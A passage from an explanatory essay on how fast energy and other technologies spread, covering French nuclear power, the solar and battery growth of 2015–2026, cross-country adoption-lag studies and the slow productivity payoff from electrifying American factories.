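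Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, replied that his cases weren't comparable with the slow ones. Most took place in a single country or province rather than worldwide. The count of years usually began after others had spent decades developing the technology. Many also replaced one device with another that used the same fuel supply, roads or wiring, whereas a transition like that from wood to coal replaced all of these together.

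They also objected to his endpoint of 25%, because other historians wait until a source reaches 50%. They therefore doubled his times, which gave a range of 6 to 32 years, excluding Brazil and Kuwait. Doubling is too much, because on the logistic curve, which they use themselves, going from 1% to 50% takes only about 1.3 times as long as going from 1% to 25% (ln 99 / ln 33). The corrected range is roughly 4 to 21 years, still far below the 47 to 69 years of the Western European transitions they compare it with. The endpoint therefore explains little of the gap, so the other three objections have to explain most of it.

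### Two of the cases: Brazilian cars and French reactors

In their reply, Grubler and colleagues refute the claim that Brazil went through an energy transition in one year. In 2003 the government introduced lower taxes for flex-fuel cars, which can burn any mixture of petrol and ethanol. These cars made up 17% of new-car sales in 2004 and 90% in 2009. But Grubler and colleagues point out that these are only shares of sales. In 2010 only 40% of the cars registered in Brazil were flex-fuel, and ethanol supplied just 18% of the energy used in road transport. Drivers can fill flex-fuel cars with petrol every week, so even the share of registered cars overstates how far Brazil had switched to ethanol.

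The starting date is also doubtful. Brazil launched its ethanol programme in 1975, and by 1981 some 90% of new cars could run on ethanol. When the flex-fuel car arrived, Brazil therefore already had ethanol producers and drivers who knew the fuel. The quick change was in the design of new cars, which manufacturers change every few years anyway. Replacing the cars already on the road can take much longer. When US regulations required catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust, they appeared in all new cars within a year but took ten years to reach 80% of the cars on the road.

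French nuclear power is much better evidence for Sovacool. In 1974, after the oil crisis, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a plan to generate all of France's electricity from nuclear reactors. Work on three plants began immediately, and France built 56 reactors in 15 years. Nuclear power supplied 4% of the country's electricity in 1970, 10% in 1978 and almost 40% in 1982. These figures are shares of the electricity people used, not of the power stations on order, so the objection to the Brazilian figures doesn't apply.

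The objection about starting dates does apply to French nuclear power. Gross and colleagues count from 1941 and date France's first commercial nuclear plant to 1959. By their definition, French nuclear power took 39 years to reach widespread use, and only the last six of those years came after Messmer's announcement. His plan sped up the construction of a technology that had already been through its formative phase.

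The objection about scale is partly right. France is only one country, and electricity is only part of its energy use, so most cars and lorries still ran on oil. But France has a large economy, and building the reactors was a much bigger undertaking than changing the lights in Swedish offices.

The third objection is the least convincing for France. The new plants fed an existing grid, and homes and factories needed no new equipment to use their power. But Grubler and colleagues also associate slow transitions with large, expensive and complicated technologies, and nuclear reactors are all three. They treat France's rapid nuclear expansion as an exception and attribute it to well-coordinated policy. In earlier work that Sovacool quotes, Grubler had pointed to centralised decisions, stable regulation, standard designs and a powerful national utility that had its own engineers.

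Even so, France fell well short of its schedule. Messmer's plan called for 80 plants by 1985 and 170 by 2000, but France took until 1989 to build its 56 reactors.

### What makes transitions slow, and what can speed them up

Past energy transitions were slow on average for several separate reasons, and a determined government or a large cost advantage can remove only some of them.

Regulation is the easiest obstacle for a government to remove, since it wrote the rules. Combined-cycle gas turbines get more electricity from the same gas by using their waste heat to drive a second turbine. Manufacturers sold the first large ones in Japan and France in 1970, but European rules restricted the use of gas for power from 1975 to 1990. After those rules ended and Britain opened its electricity market to competition, the turbines reached widespread use there in five years. Most of the 46 years listed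 for them in the table above therefore had little to do with how fast anyone could build them.

Weak incentives are harder to overcome. The buyer of a flat television can see what the extra money pays for, but electricity from a wind turbine works the same as any other, and the benefit of lower emissions goes mostly to other people. Governments can strengthen the incentive with subsidies or a carbon price, but investors have to believe that the policy will last. Titley and Warwick (2015), in *Understanding the UK Low Carbon Energy Innovation System*, complain that British energy policy tends to change with the electoral cycle and that carbon prices have been too volatile to plan around.

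Indonesia avoided the problem by giving households a free gas stove and first cylinder of gas, while cutting the subsidy for kerosene, the fuel they had been using. The number of gas stoves rose from 3 million to 43 million between 2007 and 2009. However, Grubler and colleagues note that India had run many cookstove programmes without any comparable change.

A large enough cost advantage gives people an incentive to switch without government intervention. Electric light was so much better and cheaper than gas and kerosene that it supplied more than 80% of American lighting within 25 years, whereas earlier lighting transitions in Britain took 75 to 126 years. The advantage has to be larger when the investment is larger. In one of the economist Edwin Mansfield's samples, an innovation that cost twice as much to install had to be 2.3 times as profitable to spread at the same rate. This is a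 problem for power stations because so much of their cost is upfront.

Owners keep running long-lived plants that they have already paid for unless the new technology is much cheaper. A government can order the old plants to close, as Ontario did with its coal-fired power stations. The province spent more than $21 billion on cleaner generation and another $11 billion on the grid, and closed the last coal plant in 2014, seven years after its original deadline.

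Networks may be the most stubborn cause. Grubler and colleagues compare transport in the United States and the Soviet Union, using the time each change took to go from 10% to 90% complete:

| Change | United States (years) | Soviet Union (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing steam locomotives | 12 | 13 |
| Upgrading existing track | 26 | 27 |
| Building the railway network | 54 | 37, then 44 |
| Building all transport networks | 80 | 80 |

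The railway network in Russia and then the Soviet Union grew in two waves, with midpoints in 1890, under the Tsars, and 1949. Although the Soviet government could order a railway wherever it wanted, the second wave took seven years longer than the first, and the other changes took about as long as in the United States. The bottom row probably exaggerates the delay, because a network that keeps expanding for a century as the population grows will be measured as slow even if the first few decades of building connected most of the important places. The 69-year figure for cars has the same weakness.

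Existing networks can save a lot of time. Denmark adopted combined heat and power quickly, partly because many of its towns already had pipes that carried hot water from oil-fired heating plants to homes. A new network takes time to build, even if a cost advantage attracts investors and the state settles the route and pushes through the permits.

Energy transitions take longer worldwide than in single countries partly because countries start at different times. The world total can take 60 years to change even if no country needs more than 20. Late starters often go faster because they can buy a technology that others have already improved, although they may end up using less of it. Japan's car ownership grew mostly in the few decades after 1950, but by the 1990s it was only slightly higher per person than America's had been in the 1930s. A cost advantage is more likely to change the world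 figures quickly than one government's policy, because it applies across borders.

Among Bento and Wilson's 16 technologies, those with relatively short formative phases included nuclear power, jet aircraft and fluid catalytic cracking, a process for refining petrol. All three emerged around the Second World War, when military customers hardly cared about price, tolerated risk and made firms share their inventions. Governments can therefore shorten this experimental stage if they are willing to pay for it and accept failures. How often that works is unknown, because the sample excludes wartime projects that failed.

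## Solar panels and batteries: the fast cases

Solar power and lithium-ion batteries are the strongest evidence that energy technologies don't have to take many decades to spread. After long formative phases, both have fallen in price and spread faster than most official projections assumed, although they have so far done little to reduce the world's use of fossil fuels.

### Solar power from 1954 to 2026

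The silicon solar cell dates from 1954 and was first used commercially in 1958. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that the cost of solar power has fallen more than a thousandfold since 1958, or roughly 10% a year, and that solar output had grown 44% a year for three decades, doubling about every 1.9 years. Even so, solar supplied only 1.1% of the world's electricity in 2015, 57 years after its first commercial use.

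The next ten years were very different. These figures are from *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026), a report by the energy think tank Ember. The shares for 2022 to 2024 are calculated from the report's demand figures.

| Year | Solar output (terawatt-hours) | Increase on the year before | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 256 | – | 1.1% |
| 2022 | 1,333 | – | 4.6% |
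| 2023 | 1,664 | 331 | 5.6% |
| 2024 | 2,143 | 479 | 6.9% |
| 2025 | 2,778 | 636 | 8.7% |

Solar panel prices fell 90% between 2015 and 2024, or about 23% a year. By one count, the world added 647 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counted 605 gigawatts, but the two estimates of total solar output were nearly the same, at about 2,800 terawatt-hours, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). pv magazine's *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says* (2026) reports that solar supplied just over 10% of the world's electricity in the first half of 2026, up from 8.9% a year earlier.

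If solar's share of world electricity follows a logistic curve, its rise from 1.1% to 8.7% in ten years implies a takeover time of about 20 years and a share of 50% around 2036. The share in the first half of 2026 was slightly below the 10.8% implied by that curve. Twenty years is only a little shorter than the median of 26 in Fisher and Pry's list of substitutions, but that pace is unusual for something as large as the world's electricity supply.

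### Did growth become linear after 1%?

Kramer and Haigh's second law predicts that a new energy source's growth turns from exponential to linear once it supplies about 1% of world energy. Solar reached that level in about 2023, when it produced 6 exajoules, just over 1% of world supply. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) reports that world energy supply passed 600 exajoules for the first time in 2025. Solar produced 10 exajoules that year, or 1.7% of the total.

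Solar produced 2,778 terawatt-hours in 2025. It would have produced 2,326 if it had kept adding 331 a year, as it did in 2023, and 2,642 if it had grown at 26% a year, the rate Kramer and Haigh gave for the exponential phase.

Two years is a short test, but counting solar power differently gives a longer one. Until 2024 the Energy Institute's statistics, which Evans and Nam use, counted solar power as the amount of fossil fuel needed to generate the same electricity. If power stations turn 40% of their fuel into electricity, solar passed 1% by that measure around 2019. Its yearly increase then quadrupled, from 155 terawatt-hours in 2020 to 636 in 2025, whereas linear growth would have kept the increase constant.

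The first law also fits solar badly. Under that law, a technology takes about 30 years to grow from pilot plants to 1% of world energy. Solar took 65 years from its first commercial use because it started from almost nothing, even though it grew much faster than 26% a year for the last 30 of those years.

But linear growth may begin later than Kramer and Haigh expected. Once yearly installations stop rising, output grows by a roughly constant amount each year, and in 2025 installations grew much more slowly than output. Forecasts depend heavily on when this shift happens. If solar adds 650 terawatt-hours a year from now on, it will produce about 9,300 terawatt-hours in 2035. If it keeps growing at 27% a year, its average over the past decade, it will produce about 30,000, nearly as much as the world's electricity demand in 2025.

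### Projections that were too pessimistic

Way and colleagues compared the actual yearly fall in the cost of installing solar power between 2010 and 2020 with 2,905 projections from nine teams that build large models of energy and the economy. The projections averaged 2.6% a year, and none was as high as 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. Over the ten years, costs fell by 80%, while the average projection implied a fall of 23%.

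The IEA made similar errors. It repeatedly underestimated how much solar people would install, and its projections of solar costs were consistently too high, even in scenarios with strong climate policies and rapid technical progress. Projections depend on assumptions about policy, so a miss isn't strictly a failed forecast, but that is a weak defence here because even the scenarios most favourable to solar were too pessimistic.

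Part of the cause was how modellers constrained their models. A model in which lower costs lead to more installations, and more installations lead to lower costs, can produce absurdly fast growth. Modellers therefore added limits on how quickly solar could spread and "floor costs" below which its price could not fall. Real prices fell below several of those floors. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for having a floor at all.

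Some IEA forecasts have been more reliable. Way and colleagues found that its projections were better for mature technologies such as fossil fuels. Its forecast of 2025 electric-car sales was also about right, but the IEA made it that same year, which is much easier than forecasting ten years ahead.

### How past costs become a probability range

Way and colleagues' own method starts from Wright's law, which links costs to cumulative production, and adds random shocks. A simplified version is

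$$\ln c_{t+1}-\ln c_t=-\alpha\,(\ln z_{t+1}-\ln z_t)+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $c$ is unit cost, $z$ is cumulative production, $\alpha$ is the strength of the learning effect and $\varepsilon_t$ is the shock in year $t$. Past data give an estimate of $\alpha$ and of $\sigma$, the typical size of a shock. The forecaster then assumes a path for future production and simulates many possible futures with different shocks. The middle 95% of the simulated costs form the 95% range.

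The range widens with time for two reasons. Shocks accumulate, and any error in the estimated trend matters more the further ahead it is extended. If production grows steadily and the shocks are independent, the variance of the error in log cost after $h$ years, with $m$ years of past data, is about

$$\sigma^2\left(h+\frac{h^2}{m}\right).$$

Suppose that yearly shocks are about 10% ($\sigma = 0.1$) and that there are 25 years of data. Ten years ahead, the 95% range runs from about half the central forecast to about twice it. Twenty years ahead, it runs from less than a third of the central forecast to more than three times it.

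Earlier research had tested this kind of forecast on 50 technologies. The researchers made about 6,000 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, using only the cost data available at each date. The errors were about as large as expected under the method, however many years ahead the forecast was. Way and colleagues ran a similar test on four energy technologies, and most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the forecasts' 95% ranges.

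This record is much better than that of the large models, but the tests are less demanding than they sound. Way and colleagues' test, like the earlier comparison of Wright's law with a steady yearly trend, used production figures that a real forecaster wouldn't have. The 6,000 forecasts also average about 120 per technology, so many overlap and are affected by the same surprises. Way and colleagues note that the costs of most technologies hardly fall after inflation, so the method works best for someone who already knows that a technology is one of the few that improve steadily.

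Even then, the ranges are wide. If the world moves quickly to clean energy, Way and colleagues' 95% range for the cost of solar power in 2050 is roughly $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

### Grid batteries and electric cars

Lithium-ion batteries went on sale for consumer products in 1991, but electricity grids did not use them on a large scale until much later, mainly because they were too expensive. Fulghum and colleagues report that the price of battery packs for stationary storage fell 20% in 2024 and another 45% in 2025, to $70 per kilowatt-hour. Ember's *Batteries now cheap enough to deliver solar when it is needed* (2025) puts the full cost of an installation higher, at about $125 per kilowatt-hour, which works out to about $65 for each megawatt-hour that a battery stores and releases.

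In April 2026 Ember estimated that the batteries added in 2025 could move 14% of that year's new solar output from midday to other hours. By August its figure was 18%, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage unlocks the era of ‘anytime solar’* (2026). Ember expected 34% for 2026. These percentages compare new batteries with new panels, so they are like a share of sales rather than a share of everything in use. All the world's panels produced about 7,600 gigawatt-hours on an average day in 2025, and the batteries added that year could move only 3–4% of that.

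Individual markets have changed much faster. Bulgaria had almost no grid batteries in 2023 but had 8.6 gigawatt-hours by May 2026. In California, solar and batteries met 6.8% of demand between 7 and 9 p.m. in the first half of 2023 and more than 25% in the same period of 2026, pv magazine reports.

Electric cars show the difference between sales and stock most clearly. The figures below are from the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* and include plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine.

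| 2025 | Share of new cars sold | Share of all cars in use |
|---|---|---|
| World | 25% | about 5% |
| Europe | 28% | about 5% |
| China | almost 55% | about 13% |
| Norway | about 97% | more than a third |

Almost all new cars bought in Norway are electric, but most of the cars on its roads still run only on petrol or diesel. We would expect this delay, since cars often last for well over a decade.

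Electric cars' share of sales can rise very quickly. In Türkiye it went from just over 1% in 2022 to more than 20% in 2025, partly because the registration tax on battery electric cars was 10%, compared with 45–80% on conventional ones. But American sales fell after the government ended its tax credits, and in the last quarter of 2025 they were 45% lower than a year earlier. Some of that drop occurred because people had bought early to get the credit, but Canada's sales also fell by more than 30% in 2025 after a subsidy ended.

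World sales of electric cars have grown linearly for five years, by about 3.5 million a year. The IEA projects that electric cars will make up around half of sales in 2035 without new policies. If total car sales stay near 80 million, that would require electric sales to rise by only about 2 million a year. The projection may be too low, given the agency's record on solar, although the American and Canadian figures are a reason for caution. *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (IEA, 2026) has already raised the agency's forecast for 2026 from 28% of sales to 29%.

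### Do small units spread faster?

Solar panels and battery cells are small, cheap and identical, and factories make them by the million. A nuclear plant is a huge project built mostly on site. In a 2020 paper in *Science*, Charlie Wilson, Arnulf Grubler and colleagues called the first kind of technology "granular" and the second "lumpy", and argued that granular technologies spread faster. *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonisation* (Wilson, 2023) presents the main results.

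To test the claim, they plotted the cost of one unit of each energy technology against the number of years the technology took to grow from 1% to 50% of its market. Technologies with cheaper units tended to spread faster, and unit cost accounted for about 22% of the variation in speed ($R^2 = 0.22$). The correlation was statistically significant at the 1% level but not the 0.1% level, which, given its strength, implies a sample of roughly 30 to 45 technologies.

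So the effect is probably real, but unit cost alone is a poor guide to how fast any particular technology will spread. A simple correlation also can't separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences. For example, cheap units are often consumer goods, and consumers may decide faster than electricity companies.

Two other correlations in the paper suggest why size might matter. A technology's technical lifetime rises strongly with its unit cost ($R^2$ of 0.80), so owners replace small units sooner. Technologies with smaller units also tend to have higher learning rates ($R^2$ of 0.33). A manufacturer that makes a million units a year has many more chances to improve the product than a builder who finishes one plant every few years.

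Small size doesn't seem to shorten the early stage, however. Bento and Wilson found no effect of unit size on the length of the formative phase. Solar's history is consistent with that finding, since panels were small from the beginning but still took more than half a century to reach 1% of world electricity.

### Pakistan's solar boom

Pakistan shows how quickly people can adopt a technology once other countries have made it cheap. Solar supplied 6.6% of the country's electricity in 2022 and 18.8% in 2025, according to Fulghum and colleagues. Solar output rose 75% in 2024 and 85% in 2025. If solar's share follows a logistic curve, Pakistan's pace implies a takeover time of about 11 years, compared with 20 for the world.

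Much of the growth came from distributed solar, including rooftop panels and off-grid systems. Pakistani buyers imported panels that foreign factories already made in huge numbers, so the country didn't have to spend decades developing the technology or build its own solar industry. A household could buy a few panels, or a factory a few thousand, and start using them without waiting for a utility to plan a power station.

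France's nuclear programme was about as fast by the same measure, since its growth between 1978 and 1982 implies a takeover time of about ten years. But that programme followed a national plan, while Pakistan's growth came largely from many separate decisions. Stopping or steering growth like Pakistan's would probably be harder for a government than cancelling a few reactors.

### Fossil fuels, grids and storage

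Solar's 1.7% share of world energy understates its importance, because about two-thirds of primary energy is lost before it does anything useful, mostly as waste heat from burning fuel. If nearly all solar electricity is useful, its share of useful energy could be up to 5%, which is still small. Electricity makes up only about 22% of the energy that consumers use, so solar can't supply most of the rest until people have electric cars, heaters and industrial equipment.

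Fossil fuel use has risen even as solar has grown. Evans and Nam report that wind and solar together expanded fivefold in ten years, while coal grew 6%, oil 9% and gas 21%. Every major energy source reached a record high in 2025, though fossil fuels' share of supply fell to a record low of 86.2%. So far, solar has added to world energy use more than it has replaced other sources.

Electricity is closer to a turning point. Demand rose by 849 terawatt-hours in 2025, and low-carbon sources added 887, so fossil generation fell by 38, or 0.2%. Most of solar's growth met new demand, and only the surplus displaced fossil fuels. That surplus can grow quickly. If solar's yearly increase doubled and everything else stayed the same, fossil generation would fall by nearly 4% a year. But if demand grew as fast as in 2024, fossil generation would rise again unless low-carbon sources added more than they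 did in 2025.

A high solar share also requires complementary investment. In the first half of 2026, solar met more than a quarter of world electricity demand between 11 a.m. and 2 p.m. and almost none between 8 p.m. and 5 a.m. This pattern already causes trouble in India, where coal plants have to keep running at midday to be available in the evening. Because the plants can't reduce their output below a certain level, grid operators have had to switch off some solar. In 2025, coal met more than three-quarters of the growth in India's demand between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m.

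Batteries can move power from midday to the evening, and they are getting cheap enough to do so on a large scale. In Chile, wasted wind and solar output rose 8% in 2025, but it would have risen 43% without batteries. Moving power from summer to winter is much harder, because a battery that fills and empties once a year has to recover its cost from one use a year instead of hundreds. Sunny countries near the equator need this less, so cheap panels and batteries could meet much more of their demand than of northern Europe's. Larger grids can help by carrying power from places with a surplus, although new lines and connections take time to build.

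## Adoption lags across many technologies, and the electrification of factories

Economists have estimated adoption lags for many technologies and countries at once to avoid relying on famous cases, but the averages don't explain what causes the delays. The electrification of American factories shows one reason in detail. Most of the benefit came only after owners had changed the buildings and how people worked, as well as the source of power.

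### How a curve reveals a date

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to MRI scanners and the internet, using data from 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

The data mostly record how much of a technology a country uses, such as tonnes of shipping or number of cars, not when it first arrived. Comin and Hobijn infer the date from the shape of the curve. Without the terms for income, their equation is roughly

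$$m_t = a + b\,t + c\,\ln(t-T),$$

where $m_t$ is the logarithm of use in year $t$ and $T$ is the year of adoption. The last term adds growth of $c/(t-T)$ a year, which is ten times as fast five years after adoption as it is 50 years after. If a country's growth is still slowing sharply, it must have adopted the technology recently. If its curve is already nearly straight, it adopted the technology long ago. The constant $a$ differs between countries and reflects how much of the technology they use, so a country can be an early adopter and still use very little. Comin and Hobijn estimate $b$ and $c$ from American data and apply them to every other country.

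Comin and Hobijn (2008), an earlier draft with an average lag of 47 years instead of 45, uses the example of steam and motor ships, which it dates from an American steamboat patent of 1788. The estimated adoption years are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria, so the lags range from 25 to 171 years. These aren't the years the first steamships arrived, since Japan had them well before 1901. Japan's estimate is especially doubtful because the Second World War destroyed almost all of its merchant fleet, a loss that no smooth curve can fit.

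The method also failed in 31% of the cases with enough data, where it put adoption more than ten years before the technology's invention. Some of these cases involved countries with noisy records or civil wars, and others had records that began long after adoption. Comin and Hobijn dropped these cases and a few imprecise ones, so their average covers about two-thirds of the cases they started with. They suspect that missing data on old technologies makes poor countries' lags look too short.

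Even a perfectly measured average would be a poor forecast for any one technology. The median lag in the draft was 35 years, and the standard deviation was 39. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation and differences between countries for only 18%. Still, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the same countries tend to rank high across technologies. Comin and Hobijn found elsewhere that the main predictors of a country's adoption speed were its people's skills and education, its type of government, its openness to trade and whether it had adopted earlier technologies.

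### Technologies arrive sooner, but the gap in use has grown

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, applied a similar method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. They also compared Western countries (a group that includes Japan) with the rest of the world. Their trend lines imply these typical values:

| | Technology invented in 1820 | Technology invented in 1980 |
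|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag, Western countries | 37 years | 11 years |
| Adoption lag, other countries | 79 years | 14 years |
| Intensity of use in other countries, relative to Western ones | 55% | 25% |

The gap in arrival times shrank from about four decades to about four years, while the gap in intensity of use widened. The intensity figures adjust for differences in income, so they reflect more than poorer countries buying less of everything.

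The trend in intensity is much less certain than the trend in lags. A technology's invention date explains only 11% of the variation in intensity among non-Western countries. The pattern could be a single drop around 1860 instead of a steady decline, although Comin and Mestieri found that a steady decline fits better. They estimate from their model that differences in lags and intensity together account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and non-Western countries since 1820.

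How intensively each adopter uses a technology also changes the shape of the curve. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that total use, which depends on both this intensity and the number of adopters, doesn't follow the logistic curve.

### Profit and the speed of uptake

Two classic studies help explain why some technologies spread faster than others. In a 1957 paper, the economist Zvi Griliches studied how American farmers switched from ordinary corn to hybrid seed. He fitted a separate S-curve to adoption in each area and found that farmers switched faster where hybrid seed was more profitable. Profit also influenced which areas seed companies entered first.

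Edwin Mansfield used a similar method in 1961 to study twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. He found, as mentioned earlier, that firms adopted an innovation faster when it was more profitable and more slowly when it required a large investment. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) points out that most of these innovations, unlike hybrid corn, required firms to buy new equipment.

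A farmer could plant hybrid seed in one field and go back to ordinary corn the next year. Factory owners considering electricity had a harder decision, because the most profitable way to use it often required a different factory.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American factories distributed power before electricity. A single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts connected these line shafts to shorter shafts, and more belts connected the shorter shafts to the machines. The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. When a line shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped.

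Factories probably began using electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts that carried power to the machines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. This arrangement let a factory use power from a dam some distance away. It also suited small workshops, because small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel. But the layout of the factory floor stayed the same, and steam was usually still cheaper in plants that used a lot of power.

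In the 1890s some factories began to use "group drive", in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady had 43 motors turning almost exactly a mile of shafting, or about 120 feet per motor. Group drive let managers switch off departments that had no work. It also gave architects more freedom. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with belts.

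"Unit drive" went further and gave every machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, use travelling cranes anywhere in the plant, and build lighter roofs. The US Government Printing Office added 40 presses without enlarging its building.

In the 1890s most engineers advised against unit drive except for the largest machines. Each motor had to be powerful enough for its own machine's peak load, but the machines in a group rarely reached their peaks at the same time. Unit drive could therefore need five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to prevail for nearly all large tools, but group drive still had vigorous defenders in 1926. One shoe factory in Maine kept its electrically driven line shafts until 1962.

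### Why owners didn't hurry

Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20–25%. But fuel for power was only about 0.5–3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving came to between 0.1% and 0.75% of total cost. That gave an owner with a working steam engine little reason to replace it.

The bigger benefit was higher output. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that electric drive often raised output by 20–30% with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors, and he was summarising manufacturers' own estimates, so these figures are probably too high. But even a 5% rise would have been worth much more than the coal saved. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

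These figures fit what Griliches and Mansfield found. Replacing only the engine was fairly easy but earned little. Rearranging the whole factory could earn a lot, but it cost more, interrupted production and was hard to try on a small scale. Owners building a new factory anyway could get the benefits much more cheaply than owners of existing factories.

### The productivity gains of the 1920s

The table combines Devine's figures for all American manufacturing with a rough 1919 share based on David (1990), who estimated that electricity's share of factory drive took about two decades to rise from 5% to 50%. The last three columns are indexes that equal 100 in 1879.

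| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital | Power capacity per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 | 74 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 | 75 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 | 76 |
| 1919 | about 50% | 187 | 49 | 71 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 | 96 |

Electricity took about 36 years from its first use in factories to supply half of their power. Its growth from 1899 to 1929 implies a takeover time of about 30 years, close to the median in Fisher and Pry's list.

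Productivity gains lagged behind electrification. Output per hour rose 12% between 1909 and 1919, even though electricity's share of power doubled. Output per hour then rose 72% between 1919 and 1929, as manufacturers increased their output by 64% while using 5% fewer hours of work.

One likely reason for the delay is that electricity's share of power counted a motor that turned the old line shafts the same as one on an individual machine. The last column gives indirect evidence that unit drive spread mainly after 1919. Power capacity per unit of capital hardly changed for 30 years and then rose 36% in ten, as we would expect if factories were installing many separate motors. Half the change in electricity's share of power had happened by 1919, but very little of the benefit had appeared.

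Electrification doesn't explain all of the growth in factory productivity in the 1920s. Managers were also reorganising work, the labour market was changing, and 1919 was an unusual year because the war had just ended. Evidence from individual factories would help to separate these causes, but it is scarce. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) explains that the original forms from the manufacturing census were destroyed, and uses reports from North Carolina's state government instead.

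David compared electricity with computers. In 1900, Edison's lamp and first power stations were about two decades old, as Intel's first memory chip and microprocessor were in 1990. People disappointed that computers had done little for productivity might therefore have been judging too soon. American productivity growth did speed up from about 1995, though for only about a decade. This lends some support to David's argument, but two technologies are too few to establish a standard delay.

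### Complementary investment and the productivity J-curve

Complementary investment is the spending on buildings, skills, processes and rules that a technology needs before it pays off. For factory owners, it included wiring, new layouts and sometimes new buildings. This investment can take much longer than installing the technology. It also doesn't necessarily get cheaper when the technology does, since owners would have had to rearrange their factories even if motors had been free.

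Firms that have already made such investments may adopt a new technology sooner. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, found that American public companies with OpenAI's business version of ChatGPT spent more heavily on research and on selling and administration than other companies. The researchers, some employed by OpenAI and others academics it paid, interpret this as a sign of earlier investment in organisation. But the companies with ChatGPT were also larger and more valuable, so they may simply have had more money to spend on new software.

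Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that complementary investment also distorts productivity statistics. They call this pattern the productivity J-curve because measured productivity first dips and then rises.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make ten units a year. For two years it moves ten of them to redesigning the factory and training their colleagues. Annual output falls from 1,000 units to 900, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The firm is investing in a better way of organising work, but statisticians mostly miss this kind of investment, although they would count a new motor. If the redesign then lets all 100 workers make 13 units each, measured productivity is 30% above its original level. This overstates the gain, because part of the extra output is the return on two years of work that the statistics left out.

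Factory electrification shows the J-curve's later rise more clearly than its initial dip. Output per hour grew in every decade. Output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919 before recovering, but electrification can't have caused most of that fall, because well over half of it came before 1899, when electricity supplied less than 5% of factory power. The J-curve theory doesn't strictly require productivity to fall, only to look lower than it would if statisticians counted all investment. That makes the theory hard to test while a technology is new, since a technology that never pays off can produce the same disappointing figures at first.

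### Does each technology spread faster than the last?

Many popular charts suggest that newer technologies are adopted faster than older ones. One type shows the share of American households that owned a telephone, a car, a radio, a television, a computer and a smartphone, with steeper curves for the newer products. Another shows how long products took to reach 100 million users.

The second type is particularly misleading. A hundred million people made up about 6% of the world's population in 1900 but only a little over 1% today. Many recent products are also apps or websites that work on devices people already own, so their makers don't have to wait for anyone to build a network or buy a machine. Those steps were the slow part for the telephone.

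Household charts are limited in a different way, because they mostly cover fairly cheap products that one family can decide to buy. They leave out steel furnaces, power stations and machine tools. A chart of household electricity, for example, would not show how factories adopted electric motors.

The choice of start date can matter more. Counting from the first website in 1991 makes the internet's spread look 22 years faster than counting from 1969, when the first link was made in its forerunner, the ARPANET. Fink and colleagues' estimates for 31 technologies have a similar problem. The average lag is 41 years overall, 2 years for 4G mobile networks and 56 years for solar power. They date 4G from its commercial launch in 2009 and solar from a laboratory cell in 1954. They also count people as having 4G if they live within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it.

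Comin and Hobijn's evidence for faster adoption is stronger, because it includes industrial technologies as well as consumer products. In the 2008 draft, a technology invented ten years later than another had an adoption lag 4.3 years shorter on average, and the trend was about the same before and after 1950. The trend can't continue forever, since the lag would eventually reach zero.

Their method exaggerates how quickly countries adopted the newest technologies. The data end in 2003 and the draft dates the internet from 1983, so no country could have a recorded internet adoption lag of more than 20 years. Countries that hadn't yet adopted it don't raise the average. This bias can't explain much of the older trend, though. Comin and Mestieri estimate average lags of about 70 years for railways, which they date from 1825, and 36 years for cars, which they date from 1885. Both had existed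 for more than a century by 2003.

There are also many exceptions. Fink and colleagues date the mobile phone, the personal computer and the modern electric car to the same year, 1973. They estimate a lag of 14 years for both the phone and the computer, and 37 years for the electric car.

Newer technologies tend to reach countries sooner, especially poorer ones. The evidence that people also use them as intensively is weaker. Fink and colleagues find that the gap in intensity has begun to close for technologies invented since 1990, but the only such technologies in their data are three generations of mobile network, all measured by signal coverage. None of these studies shows that firms now reorganise their work more quickly, and slow reorganisation is what held back the gains from factory electrification.

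### What the averages leave out

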